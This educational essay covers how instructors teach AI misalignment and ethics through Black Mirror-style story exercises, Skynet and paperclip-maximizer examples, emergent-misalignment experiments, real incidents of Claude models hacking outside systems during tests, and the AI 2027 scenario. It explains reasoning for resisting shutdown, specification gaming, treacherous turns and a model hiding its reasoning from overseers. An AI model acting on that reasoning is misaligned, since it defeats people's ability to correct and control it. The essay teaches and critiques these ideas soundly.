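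In the final step, "Light Mirror", students ask what would prevent this future. Fiesler thinks it is too easy to answer that there should be a law, so she pushes them to say what the people building the technology could do. In this example, the developers could stop scoring eye contact and test the software with autistic applicants before selling it. That might not be enough, because the software could still penalise autistic applicants for long pauses or a flat tone of voice. An employer could offer a work trial to anyone who asks, and a regulator could ban employers from sharing scores. The group can also ask whether anyone needs the software at all.

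The term "Light Mirror" has had two meanings. In How We Get To Next, Fiesler uses it for an episode in which technology makes life better, which students plot after a separate discussion of prevention. Klassen and Fiesler, like Johnson-Matthews, use it for prevention. Mozilla's *The Black Mirror Writers' Room* describes a session Fiesler ran in which participants consider what regulation, design and social change could do now. Preventing the events of Dana's episode would put her back where she was before the software arrived, possibly facing a human interviewer who also dislikes people who look away, whereas a hopeful episode would have to improve on that situation.

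### What twelve instructors noticed

Klassen and Fiesler found the twelve instructors they interviewed mainly through a sign-up list in the exercise's slides and through social media. Two had independently invented similar exercises, and all twelve had volunteered, so the group probably includes few teachers who tried the exercise once and gave up on it.

Many of the classes took place in 2020 or 2021, so COVID-19 was, unsurprisingly, a common topic. One class imagined a contact tracing system that punished people for breaking quarantine. Other frequent topics were work, surveillance, medicine and the unintended effects of well-meant technology. In one episode, only the rich could afford to live in a society on Mars designed for privacy. In another, a medical app had replaced human diagnosis and then failed to recognise a pandemic.

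The instructors mostly liked the exercise and often called it "fun". It suited online teaching because students could talk in small groups while the instructor watched them work on their slides. Instructors who ran it towards the end of a course could see whether students were able to combine ideas from several weeks. One machine learning instructor liked that it got students to think about ethics without a lecture from him. He was happy to explain an algorithm but felt it wasn't his role to tell students about ethics.

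The exercise worked less well for students who didn't know *Black Mirror*. An instructor at a British design school doubted that it would have gone so well if her students hadn't all watched the series, and Neil Ernst of the University of Victoria in Canada pointed out that students who speak English as a second language may not have seen much science fiction in English. Some instructors also expected to have to explain the series more as it gets older. A teacher can solve most of these problems by showing an episode first, if there is time.

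A harder problem is that a dystopia invented for class may already be real for some students. Ernst worried about asking a class to imagine secret police using facial recognition when some students might come from countries where the police already use it. The invented setting gives these students no distance from the subject. Another instructor could recognise the work of his students from mainland China by themes such as social credit. He doesn't say whether they found the exercise upsetting, but a teacher should at least let students choose their own topic.

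Morgan Ames of the University of California, Berkeley, raised the most important objection. When she worked as a user experience designer, her colleagues almost always imagined users as middle-class white people. People speculate from their own experience unless someone prompts them carefully, so an exercise meant to widen students' view of who gets hurt can reproduce the view they came with. The television series adds to the problem. Johnson-Matthews tells her class that many episodes have white protagonists from the middle or upper classes, although technology disproportionately harms marginalized people, and she shows them news stories as evidence of that harm.

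The interviews give some support to Ames's worry. Klassen and Fiesler asked about social justice, and the instructors recalled stories about social class and several about gender, but none explicitly about race. The closest was one in which predictive policing decides at birth who will become a criminal, and the birth rate in marginalised communities falls. Most of the instructors also said that their classes had few students who were Black, Indigenous or people of color. The instructors were recalling only a handful of episodes, so students may have written about race in others. Still, facial recognition and predictive policing are both standard topics for the exercise, so it is striking that none of the twelve instructors offered an example.

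All of this evidence concerns what instructors thought of the exercise. Klassen and Fiesler didn't interview students, compare their pitches with other coursework or check whether they got better at anticipating harm. Several instructors believed their students had become more aware of consequences. They may be right, but a lively class can give that impression even if students remember nothing a month later. Klassen and Fiesler doubt that one session would have a deep or permanent effect, and suggest giving students many such exercises over a degree.

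### Why the stories are so bleak

Students in the Writers Room imagine terrible futures partly because that is the assignment. They choose a technology that troubles them, look for possible harms and write a "cautionary tale" in the style of Black Mirror, a series famous for unhappy endings. Dan McQuillan of Goldsmiths, University of London, noticed that many of his students' stories were about work, and thought this expressed their anxiety about finding jobs. That seems a plausible explanation for their choice of subject. But the unhappy endings are no evidence that the students expected things to end badly, since the exercise called for them.

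In *Black Mirror Pedagogy*, Krutka, Caines and colleagues (2021) go further and write most of the dystopia for the students. They offer a template with blanks for a technology, a company, a group with power and a vulnerable group. The next lines describe whatever technology the students enter as "not a tool, but a weapon intended to hurt people". The instructions point out that a student could choose a toaster, and the completed story would still have it worsening inequality, damaging the environment and exploiting somebody for profit.

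Krutka and colleagues do this deliberately, to correct students' optimism about technology. They had already tried giving students a list of questions about technology, but the answers were often shallow, perhaps because students in the United States hear so much about progress from technology companies. They tell students to change the template freely and to analyse the finished story with the original questions. The exercise is a reasonable way to start discussion in a class that can't think of anything wrong with its favourite app, but a bad way to find out whether the app does harm, because the template assumes that it does and that the harm is intentional. The autistic applicant's story would be hard to fit into the template, since the applicant could be harmed without anyone at the software company intending it.

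Hopeful stories are also harder to write. Fiesler admits in How We Get To Next that the Light Mirror plots tend to be less compelling, and suspects that this is why "evil tech" is so common in science fiction. The hopeful part also usually comes last in the lesson plan, so it is the first part dropped if a class runs out of time. Andrea Grover of the University of Nebraska at Omaha wanted more discussion of how to protect people and create good outcomes. Another instructor wished he had done more debriefing, because so many of his students' scenarios were close to current technology.

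Kohno and Johnson avoided some of this by having every group ask about the best outcome as well as the worst before starting on the plot, which other teachers could easily copy. The exercises give students a lot of practice at imagining failure but very little at judging its probability. It would also help to have students estimate how likely their episode is, or say what they would expect to see within two years if it were coming true. Nobody in these classes measured whether students left more frightened than they arrived, so the objection about alarm remains unanswered.

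### When Black women and femmes write the episodes

*Putting the "Black" in Black Mirror* (Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler, 2026) describes a series of design workshops that ran the Writers Room with Black women and femmes, a term for people with a feminine identity or style who may or may not be women. The steps were familiar, but the episodes were about survival, resistance and technology that people had reimagined for their own purposes. Participants wrote allegories about social justice using counter-storytelling, which means telling a story from the perspective of people the usual version leaves out. They criticised existing systems and imagined alternatives that would free people from them, whereas hopeful plots had been the weaker part of the exercise in Fiesler's classes.

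A smaller project had similar results. *Hopeful Failure* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops in which ten Black Americans developed stories about AI together. The participants kept imagining algorithms going wrong and machines malfunctioning, but these breakdowns didn't lead to collapse. Unlike Forster's city, which dies when the Machine stops, the characters began to cope around the time the automation failed, as they rediscovered their own abilities and those of their communities.

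The stories probably changed partly because the writers did, but the framing was different too. Klassen and colleagues drew on Afrofuturism, a tradition that uses technology and science fiction to imagine Black futures, often as a form of liberation. *What If AI Carried Her Imagination?* (2026), which describes a weekend storytelling programme for Black girls, calls Afrofuturism an optimistic act of creation. The programme encouraged the girls to write new versions of traditional characters. People told that the future is theirs to design may well write more hopeful stories than people told that they are writing for *Black Mirror*, whatever their race. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same instructions to different groups, which none of these projects did.

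Teachers can use the finding without settling the question. They shouldn't leave it to the two or three Black students in a class to bring up race, especially since Ames has noticed that students in a minority sometimes hold back their views to avoid standing out. A teacher can assign each group a protagonist unlike its members and a reading by someone in the protagonist's position. Brewer's students wrote about an autistic job applicant after reading about hiring in a course on accessibility, and there is no sign that they needed an autistic classmate to suggest it.

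### How researchers choose and report these methods

Computing researchers use invented futures for many purposes besides teaching. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) searched a decade of papers in the ACM's digital library and found 59 full studies that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. About two appeared each year until 2020, then 11 in 2022, 14 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. Just over a third of the 59 were mainly about AI, and all but one of those appeared in 2022 or later.

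The largest group, 22 studies, used scenarios to learn what people needed or valued. In 12, marginalised groups imagined futures of their own. Ten, including the Black Mirror interviews, were meant to provoke ethical reflection, and another ten to anticipate threats, as Kohno and Johnson's students did. The remaining five explored how people reacted to novel technologies. These purposes call for different evidence. Researchers who want to know what a group of tenants fears about smart locks can treat the tenants' stories as the result, but when a teacher uses stories to make students better at noticing harm, somebody still has to check whether the students improved.

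Participants often had less control than the word "participatory" suggests. In 21 of the studies, they only gave feedback or chose between options, and experts had written nearly all of those scenarios. Participants ran the process and had authority over the outcome in just five. For *Black to the Future*, Klassen, Mendy and colleagues (2024) worked with Black women, femmes and non-binary people. The participants brainstormed aloud together, and the researchers then turned their ideas into scenarios and digital artefacts. Barnett and colleagues count the project as a collaboration, one level below full ownership. Students who write their own pitches have more say over the story than these participants did, although the teacher has usually chosen the genre.

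Researchers don't agree on a name for this method. Barnett and colleagues found six, of which "speculative design" was the most common, and they warn that people who know only one may miss work that uses the others. Their own review illustrates the problem. They didn't search for "design fiction" or "science fiction prototyping", and their sources don't include *What Would You Do?*, even though it appeared at an ACM conference in 2018. A teacher looking for evidence on student-written futures has to search under all of these names.

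The reporting is also often vague. Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, reviewed 32 cases because earlier work didn't make clear how such activities were organised or how their design affected the resulting ethical reasoning. For example, a teacher can't easily learn from this literature whether students reason better alone or in groups, or before or after a lecture on ethics.

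Whether to include ethical frameworks does look like an important choice. *Creative anticipatory ethical reasoning with scenario analysis and design fiction*, by York and Conley, describes combining them with scenarios and design fiction in five sections of an introductory course on science, technology and society. The Writers Room doesn't require frameworks, and a group can finish a good pitch without saying why the outcome is wrong. In the hiring episode, a utilitarian would want to know how many people the software excludes and whether it helps others find suitable work. A deontologist might object to judging anyone by their eye contact, even if the scores were accurate. The two would also propose different remedies, so the frameworks would be most useful just before the Light Mirror discussion.

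### Applying the steps to superintelligence

All of these exercises begin with something that students can examine. Students can examine today's AI models, but they have no early version of a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, to extrapolate from. Barnett and colleagues left out technologies that were entirely fictional as of spring 2025, such as ones that manipulate time or dreams. Superintelligence would have been hard to classify under that rule, because it doesn't exist but people are trying to build it.

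The difficulty begins when students choose a current technology and extend it. Fiesler thinks that such speculation works best when there is a "foreseeable straight line" from what people can already do. Experts disagree about what lies between present models and superintelligence, so students who go one step beyond a current model get a slightly better chatbot, and those who want a superintelligence have to skip the steps between. One of Fiesler's classes did this, starting with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, and arriving at a "benevolent" AI that keeps the peace by manipulating the emotions of everyone on Earth. The AI then realises that the planet is overpopulated, and things get worse. The manipulation is a fair extension of targeted advertising, but a group can finish its pitch without answering a sceptic's questions about who gave the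 AI its aim, why it began to care about population and why nobody could turn it off.

Another pitch that Brewer described is a better starting point. A home assistant imposes stricter and stricter routines, ignoring its owner's wish for company and a life outside, until the owner is a prisoner in the house. This is misalignment within one household, and students can trace it to an ordinary instruction, perhaps to keep the owner safe and healthy. They can then make the system more capable in one respect at a time. At first the owner can unplug it. Later it might talk the owner out of doing so, and later still it might control the power supply. At each stage the group has to explain what the system can now do and why the previous safeguard no longer works. This is slower than jumping to the end, but it replaces the missing technology with a chain of claims that classmates can challenge. A researched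 scenario such as *AI 2027* already contains such a chain, so students have less to invent.

When a scenario ends in a disaster that kills everyone, students can answer the question of what could go wrong with "everyone dies" and learn nothing about how it would happen. The choice of whose story to tell also matters less, because students don't need a particular victim to see a harm that falls on everyone. That choice can still be useful if they pick someone who might have prevented the disaster, such as a tester who sees a strange result the day before a release and has to decide whether to report it. The story then takes place while people still have choices, and it involves pressures that the students may face at work.

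A 100-word pitch is a poor format for the subject because it has room for the premise and the catastrophe but little of what happens between them. Kohno and Johnson's outline is better because students have to list events in order, but they can still fail to explain why one event leads to the next. Johnson explains why his robots go to church, but his outline doesn't make clear why a harmless irrational habit would lead them to murder a bodyguard. A teacher could ask students to add a sentence after each event explaining why it follows from the previous one.

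The Light Mirror step is the hardest to do well and the most worth keeping. Developers can test a change to interview software on real applicants, but a class has no way to test whether an off switch would stop a superintelligence, so the story's author decides whether it works.

Students can still ask by what date someone would have had to act. Mauri and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change early, when its effects are hardest to predict, and hardest to change once those effects are clear. With a superintelligence that resists correction, waiting for clear effects could mean waiting until nobody can change it. Students who work backwards from that point will reach decisions about existing systems, such as who in a company can halt a training run and what evidence would persuade them to do it. They can look up how companies answer those questions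 now and develop the answers further.

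## Teaching misaligned AI with Skynet, the paperclip maximizer and experiments on real models

Teachers have documented three ways to explain why a capable AI system might pursue an aim nobody intended: showing a film, describing a thought experiment, and having students make a real model misbehave. These approaches explain different parts of the idea, and the stories also leave students with some false beliefs about how AI goes wrong.

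### Two films for an AI course

*Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* has two cases based on films, *Robot & Frank* and *Terminator 2*, and a third about biased algorithms. A teacher who is short of time can cover the ethical issues, the frameworks and one case in a single lecture.

In *Robot & Frank*, Frank, a retired jewel thief with dementia, gets a robot carer from his children. Its top priority is his health. When he refuses to exercise, the robot tells him that if he dies, it will have failed and will lose its memory. It later admits that it said this only to coerce him and doesn't care about its memory. It also helps him rob his rich neighbours, because planning a burglary keeps his mind and body busy.

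The catastrophic case is a scene from *Terminator 2* in which a robot from the future explains how Skynet, a military AI, will almost exterminate humanity. Stealth bombers with a new kind of computer fly without pilots and have a perfect record, so the government puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence. Skynet learns fast and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997. When people panic and try to switch it off, it launches missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counter-attack will destroy its enemies at home.

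Students can ask how to design a system that acts ethically, or how the people who build it should act. The article raises both questions and then applies three frameworks to the case.

The article starts with deontology, using Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which a national defence system may have to do, so Skynet could never have followed it. Asimov later added a law that puts humanity as a whole first. That law would have stopped Skynet from starting a nuclear war, but also made it useless as a deterrent, since no enemy would fear a system that can't retaliate. According to the article, no other set of rules is likely to work better. This is a good lesson, but it covers only rules for the machine. A deontologist would also ask whether officials may give anything the power to kill millions of people without a human decision.

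A utilitarian has to decide whose welfare counts, but the attack is clearly wrong unless Skynet counts only its own. A utilitarian Skynet would still have the same trouble with deterrence, and the article suggests that the fault may lie with mutually assured destruction, the policy of preventing nuclear war by threatening to destroy anyone who starts one. Students could object that if the threat does prevent wars, a utilitarian has some reason to build a system that will carry it out, and must weigh that against the chance that the system launches when it shouldn't. The film is about that chance, but the article's utilitarian analysis leaves it out.

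Virtue ethics shifts the discussion from Skynet to the people who approved it. If they had had practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a complicated situation calls for, they would probably never have deployed it. This reading gives students a less violent way to prevent the war than the hero's plan to go after the developer. But it is a bit too easy, because the officials had seen the bombers fly without a single failure. Students would learn more from working out what a wise official would have made of that record. One answer is that flying a bomber is a different task from deciding when to start a war, so the flight record is weak evidence that Skynet would make that decision well.

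The article concludes that the problem was people giving Skynet control of nuclear weapons when they couldn't anticipate what it would do in untested circumstances. It doesn't blame Skynet's intelligence, which it puts not far beyond the state of the art in 2017. This conclusion is right about Skynet and gives students something practical to recommend. But it only covers power that people hand over on purpose, while much of the worry about superintelligence is that a system could acquire power nobody gave it.

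The scene is also misleading about how AI fails. Skynet is reliable until 2:14 and an enemy afterwards, so students may conclude that AI is safe until it becomes self-aware, and that it does harm out of malice. One of the article's discussion questions suggests a better reading: was it reasonable for Skynet, as a critical part of national defence, to fight back against threats to its existence? A defence system with orders to protect itself might treat its own operators as attackers when they try to shut it down. On this reading, Skynet doesn't have to become self-aware to attack, because it is following its orders in a situation that nobody considered when writing them.

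*Robot & Frank* teaches misalignment with much less effort. The robot is never hostile, but it does harm because its goal, Frank's health, leaves out nearly everything else his children would have wanted it to respect, such as other people's property. It is probably the best choice for a teacher who has time for only one film. Its weakness is scale, since the robot's worst crime is a burglary and the film is unlikely to make viewers think about extinction.

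### Playing the paperclip maximizer

In his 2003 paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI with an equally harmless aim, to have as many paperclips as possible, and a much worse outcome. In the wording quoted by downes.ca's *Universal Paperclips*, the AI devotes all its energy to getting paperclips and improving itself, and resists any attempt to divert it. Eventually it turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

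The paperclip maximizer story combines two ideas that are worth teaching separately. One is goal misspecification, in which designers give a system a different aim from the one they had in mind. A factory owner who asks for as many paperclips as possible means as many as people will buy, made without hurting anyone, but would never think to say so. Much simpler systems already have this problem. A 2020 post from Google DeepMind collects examples, including a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The arm was rewarded according to the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

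An upside-down block is harmless, but TDWI (2026), a training organisation for data professionals, explains why the same mistake matters more in a capable system. When a weak system pursues the wrong objective, people can repair the damage. A system that can plan, gain influence and resist interference is much harder to correct, so people need to fix its objective before they build it.

The other idea is instrumental convergence, which means that systems with very different goals have reasons to do some of the same things. Suppose a system estimates that it will make a million paperclips if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off now, and that there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will. If it does nothing, it will make 900,000 paperclips on average. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up 10,000 paperclips, the average rises to 990,000, so it does. The arithmetic is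 the same for a system that makes vaccines. Money, computers and raw materials are likewise useful for almost any large project. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that an AI working on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

Teachers should point out that the calculation assumes a system that pursues results over a long period, understands that people can switch it off, and gives no weight to their reasons for wanting to. A program that answers one question and stops meets few of these conditions. The argument shows what a system that meets them would have reason to do, but students still have to ask whether anyone is building one.

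Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, turned the thought experiment into a free browser game, *Universal Paperclips*, which he released on 9 October 2017. The player is the AI. GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* describes the game as starting in a humble factory, where the player buys wire and makes clips, and ending somewhere after the fall of humanity. Schmalzer (2019), in *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, calls playing it "thinking like the computer".

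Players also get a feel for exponential growth. Vice describes a player who stared for a long time at a counter showing 0.000000000000 per cent of the universe explored. Then the number moved, and over the next few hours it climbed to 1 per cent, then 20. He was unexpectedly upset to be running out of universe to explore, a reaction that is hard to get with a graph.

At the University of Washington Bothell, the game is a first-week assignment. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, describes an introductory AI course that 46 students took that spring. They played the game, recorded their milestones in a shared spreadsheet and wrote two or three pages connecting what had happened to five topics:

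1. Instrumental convergence, and how the player's smaller goals changed along the way.
2. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal.
3. The problem of giving AI the right values, and specification gaming, which is DeepMind's name for behaviour like the robot arm's.
4. The treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough not to, and the limits of human oversight.
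5. Whether an agent that perfectly does what its designers specified can be evil, or whether they are responsible.

The last topic suits a game particularly well, because students have just destroyed humanity in the game and know that they did it to make a number go up, without malice. Pisan likes that students produce the behaviour instead of reading about it, but he makes no claims about what they learned.

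Pisan cites DeepMind's post as the source of the idea of specification gaming, but the assignment he describes doesn't include the post's examples. Adding them would improve it. After playing the game, a student could reasonably say that Lantz made the player take over the universe as a joke. The robot arm is harder to dismiss that way, because its designers wanted it to stack a block and it didn't. Pisan's students also study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, using a well-known set of Pac-Man projects. A teacher could ask them to write a reward for Pac-Man that sounds sensible but leads to unintended behavior.

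The story's main flaw is that the maximizer has a single goal, fixed from the start, and takes it literally. In the game, that goal is always on the screen and every player understands it. Students may conclude that the whole problem is careless wording, as in tales about genies, and that a longer instruction would solve it. But today's language models acquire their tendencies from training on huge amounts of text and then on examples and feedback, and nobody writes those tendencies down. A developer can give a clear instruction and still get a model that behaves badly for reasons nobody understands.

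Pisan's course could have corrected this impression, because students were supposed to build a small language model from scratch. When class time ran short, team projects took over the weeks planned for the model, and only an optional reading remained. Students spent part of the first week playing as a paperclip maximizer but never built the kind of system they use every day. Several complained in their evaluations that building the model was the part they had most wanted.

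Lantz doesn't seem to have meant the game as a prophecy. He calls himself an optimist in an interview quoted by Bailiwick Express, and thinks a lot of people misunderstand Bostrom's point.

### Making a real model misbehave

In autumn 2025 the computer scientist Boaz Barak taught CS 2881R, a graduate course on AI safety at Harvard. He got 274 expressions of interest. To apply, students had to reproduce a version of a result called emergent misalignment as "homework zero". Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) announced the assignment in July and offered to repay up to $40 in computing costs.

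In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment and several later ones. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without warning of it. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected, but it also gave terrible answers to questions unrelated to code. These included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. After the same kind of training, the figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent.

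The control experiments are just as useful for teaching. A model trained on examples in which the user asked for insecure code, say for a security class, didn't become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as their content.

Barak's applicants worked from a follow-up by Turner and colleagues, which produced the effect in much smaller models. Chooi, Siwek and Wang, three students who wrote up the first class, explain that some of these models had only half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They add that the training data could be other kinds of bad advice, such as risky financial tips. In an experiment of this kind, students train a model on bad advice about one narrow subject, ask it about unrelated subjects, and have another model score its answers.

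A student who has done this has seen a model become misaligned without becoming self-aware like Skynet, and can identify the training data that caused the misalignment. The result also differs from the paperclip maximizer, because nobody gave the model a goal that it followed too literally. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed".

However, the exercise teaches only half of the idea. The model does something nobody asked for, but with half a billion parameters it isn't capable enough to resist anyone. Students still need the argument about switching the system off to see why the same failure could be dangerous in a more capable model. Teachers should also warn them that if a model writes that AI should enslave humans, the sentence isn't evidence of a plan to do it, even though it sounds like a film villain's.

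Experiments have another advantage over stories: classmates can check them by running a different version. Nobody can rerun *Terminator 2* without a self-aware Skynet to see whether the war still happens. In the first class, a student named Valerio Pepe asked whether good behaviour spreads too. He trained a small model on its own careful answers about bioethics, and its alignment score on questions about environmental policy rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100. But when he trained the same kind of model on its own answers to ordinary requests, its score on a different set of questions rose even more, from 76.6 to 87.9. The first improvement may therefore have had little to do with ethics.

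Students also study behavior in real models that the films don't show. For a final project listed in Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), Chooi, Wang and two others studied how one model can pass a trait, such as a preference for owls, to another through lists of numbers that seem unrelated to owls.

### Did the experiments make the subject less speculative?

In the official evaluation from Harvard (2025), 35 students gave the course an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. But they had all done a research assignment over the summer to get in, so they were probably keener than most.

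The course staff also ran their own survey, which 21 of 69 students answered, and used ChatGPT to summarise the replies. According to the summary, many students said that the course helped them separate speculative concerns from concrete technical problems. Teachers would hope for this result from experiments, but a chatbot's summary of a minority's answers is thin evidence for it. In the official evaluation, one student wrote that AI safety was "no longer a nebulous topic". Another found the content "still pretty speculative", and a third thought this especially true of lectures on AI's effects on society, which are the hardest to turn into an experiment.

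The same comments are relevant to the dismissal and alarm objections, because students moved in different directions. One now considered AI safety the world's most important problem. Another had learned to approach AI's rapid growth with cautious optimism rather than fear. A third took some misalignment risks more seriously but still expected the harms to be mundane, such as scams and lost jobs. A handful of comments can't establish how the class changed on average, but the course didn't push everyone towards panic.

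The most critical student wrote that the course took the industry's work on AI safety "as gospel" and left too little time for argument. The student also complained that posting nearly every session on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. Barak also works at OpenAI, which the syllabus for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) discloses as a potential conflict of interest. Somebody still chooses which results students reproduce, so even real experiments aren't necessarily neutral.

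The course included imagined futures. For the first class, students read *AI 2027* alongside an essay arguing that AI is a normal technology like electricity. The class notes list risks "from classic to sci-fi" and add that "sci-fi" isn't an insult, because many real things were once science fiction. The last session, on 4 December 2025, was called "AI 2035 - Possible Futures of AI".

In his announcement for the course, Barak also sketches nine futures for the next decade, from stagnation to utopia to catastrophe, with figures for economic growth, life expectancy and deaths. He says the figures are only illustrative and that o3, an OpenAI model, produced them by interpreting other people's predictions. Checking them would be a good exercise in scepticism. In the catastrophe, up to seven billion people die, but the economy shrinks by only 30 per cent. Life expectancy falls by three years annually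 from the fourth year of the decade, a total of about 21 years, but the table gives 30. Students who have just spent a week checking a model's outputs should be well prepared to find such mistakes.

### Real incidents as class material

Teachers can now also use cases in which misaligned behaviour did real harm. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model was asked to find a secret in a fictional target's system and was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

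The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. A research model wrongly concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, then stopped when it discovered the mistake. When Anthropic re-ran that moment, the model usually carried on. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour was the most worrying. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite clear evidence that they weren't, and in re-runs it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

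Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. It also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. Anthropic is judging its own products here, though it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate.

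Neither of the famous stories fits these incidents well. Skynet fights for its existence and the paperclip maximizer tries to turn the universe into paperclips, whereas these models were trying to finish an exercise, without regard for who got hurt. The robot in *Robot & Frank*, which steals because stealing helps with its task, is a closer match. The incidents also complicate the lesson that the article drew from Skynet, that people shouldn't give an AI too much power. Nobody decided to give these models access to outside systems, so a class would have to discuss how to prevent accidents as well as bad decisions.

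The most useful part of the assessment for a class may be a correction. In July, Anthropic said that the incidents looked more like operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. In September, it wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. A teacher could hand out the July explanation, ask students how they would test it, and then show them the September correction. The assessment is enough for this exercise, and an ethics class doesn't need the technical details of the attacks.

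The incidents are much better evidence than another film for a student who thinks that misaligned AI exists only in films. They show that a model can harm outsiders while pursuing a task that people gave it, and that its own account of its actions can mislead the people who check. This doesn't mean that a catastrophe is likely.

### When AI models read the stories

AI models learn from online text, including stories about AI. Some researchers therefore worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models trained on a lot of text about treacherous AI come to behave treacherously. If that happens, a class that publishes its stories about machine takeovers might make the problem slightly worse.

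In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training several otherwise similar models on different text. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the current model's own goals.

The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. A model trained with extra text about misaligned AI, which made up about 1 per cent of its training data, chose it 51 per cent of the time. The extra text included science fiction passages and film plots as well as articles and research papers. The effect was small and appeared only on questions that matched the added text. On a second set of questions that didn't match it, both models chose the misaligned action 40 per cent of the time.

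Developers normally train a model further to turn it into a helpful assistant. After that step, the model with the extra bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary one. But the increase in misaligned choices lasted when Tice and colleagues added the text near the end of the initial training instead of throughout.

Adding text about AI behaving well made a much bigger difference. A model trained with it chose the misaligned action only 9 per cent of the time, and did just as well on the second set of questions. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate to 31 per cent. The filter removed general discussion of AI along with menacing characters like HAL 9000, so this doesn't show that science fiction in particular caused the misaligned choices. All of the models were far smaller than the best current ones, and choosing between two written options is a simple test.

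For a class, the amount of text matters most. If thirty students each publish a 100-word *Black Mirror* pitch, they add about 4,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read). Tice and colleagues added about five billion during the main stage of training, more than a million times as much. The comparison is rough because nobody knows whether the amount needed grows with the size of the model. Still, even ten thousand such classes would write less than 1 per cent of what the experiment used. Teachers have no good reason to keep students' stories offline on this account. Someone planning to generate and publish millions of takeover stories with AI should consider the possible effect more carefully.

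The experiment suggests an assignment. In many of the helpful examples, an AI in a high-stakes situation considers the harmful action and decides against it. Students could write such a scene as the Light Mirror ending to a takeover story and explain why this AI declines when the one in their first version didn't. Their stories are unlikely to improve any models. Tice and colleagues also tried long stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and these worked much less well than short, direct descriptions of an AI making a hard choice.

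## AI 2027, a forecast written as a story

Students who write their own takeover stories often skip the steps between today's models and a superintelligent one. *AI 2027* describes these steps month by month up to the autumn of 2027, then splits into two endings. An AI wipes out humanity in 2030 in one ending, while people stay in control in the other, partly through luck.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the scenario as a website on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the research organisation RAND's forecasting leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had worked on AI safety and policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who specialises in AI chips; and the blogger Scott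 Alexander.

Lifland says in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he wrote most of a first draft in early 2024. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team wrote the race ending first, and they say on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website that they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome.

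Kokotajlo had written a similar scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he predicted models that reason in writing, American limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs. That is an impressive record, although it comes from a single scenario and his own team chose which correct predictions to list.

### The plot

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but handle longer tasks badly. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps it make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it otherwise would. Each model helps build a better one, which speeds up research further, and this feedback loop drives the rest of the plot.

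China is short of advanced chips, so its government pulls the country's AI researchers into one project. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The theft brings China much closer to OpenBrain and intensifies the race between China and the United States.

In March 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-3, which programs better than any human. The company runs 200,000 copies, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because other parts of the research become bottlenecks and extra programming helps less and less. Agent-3 also stops writing out its reasoning in English and instead passes itself long lists of numbers that people can't read, so its developers lose one of their best ways to check on it. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and OpenBrain makes a year's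 worth of algorithmic progress every week.

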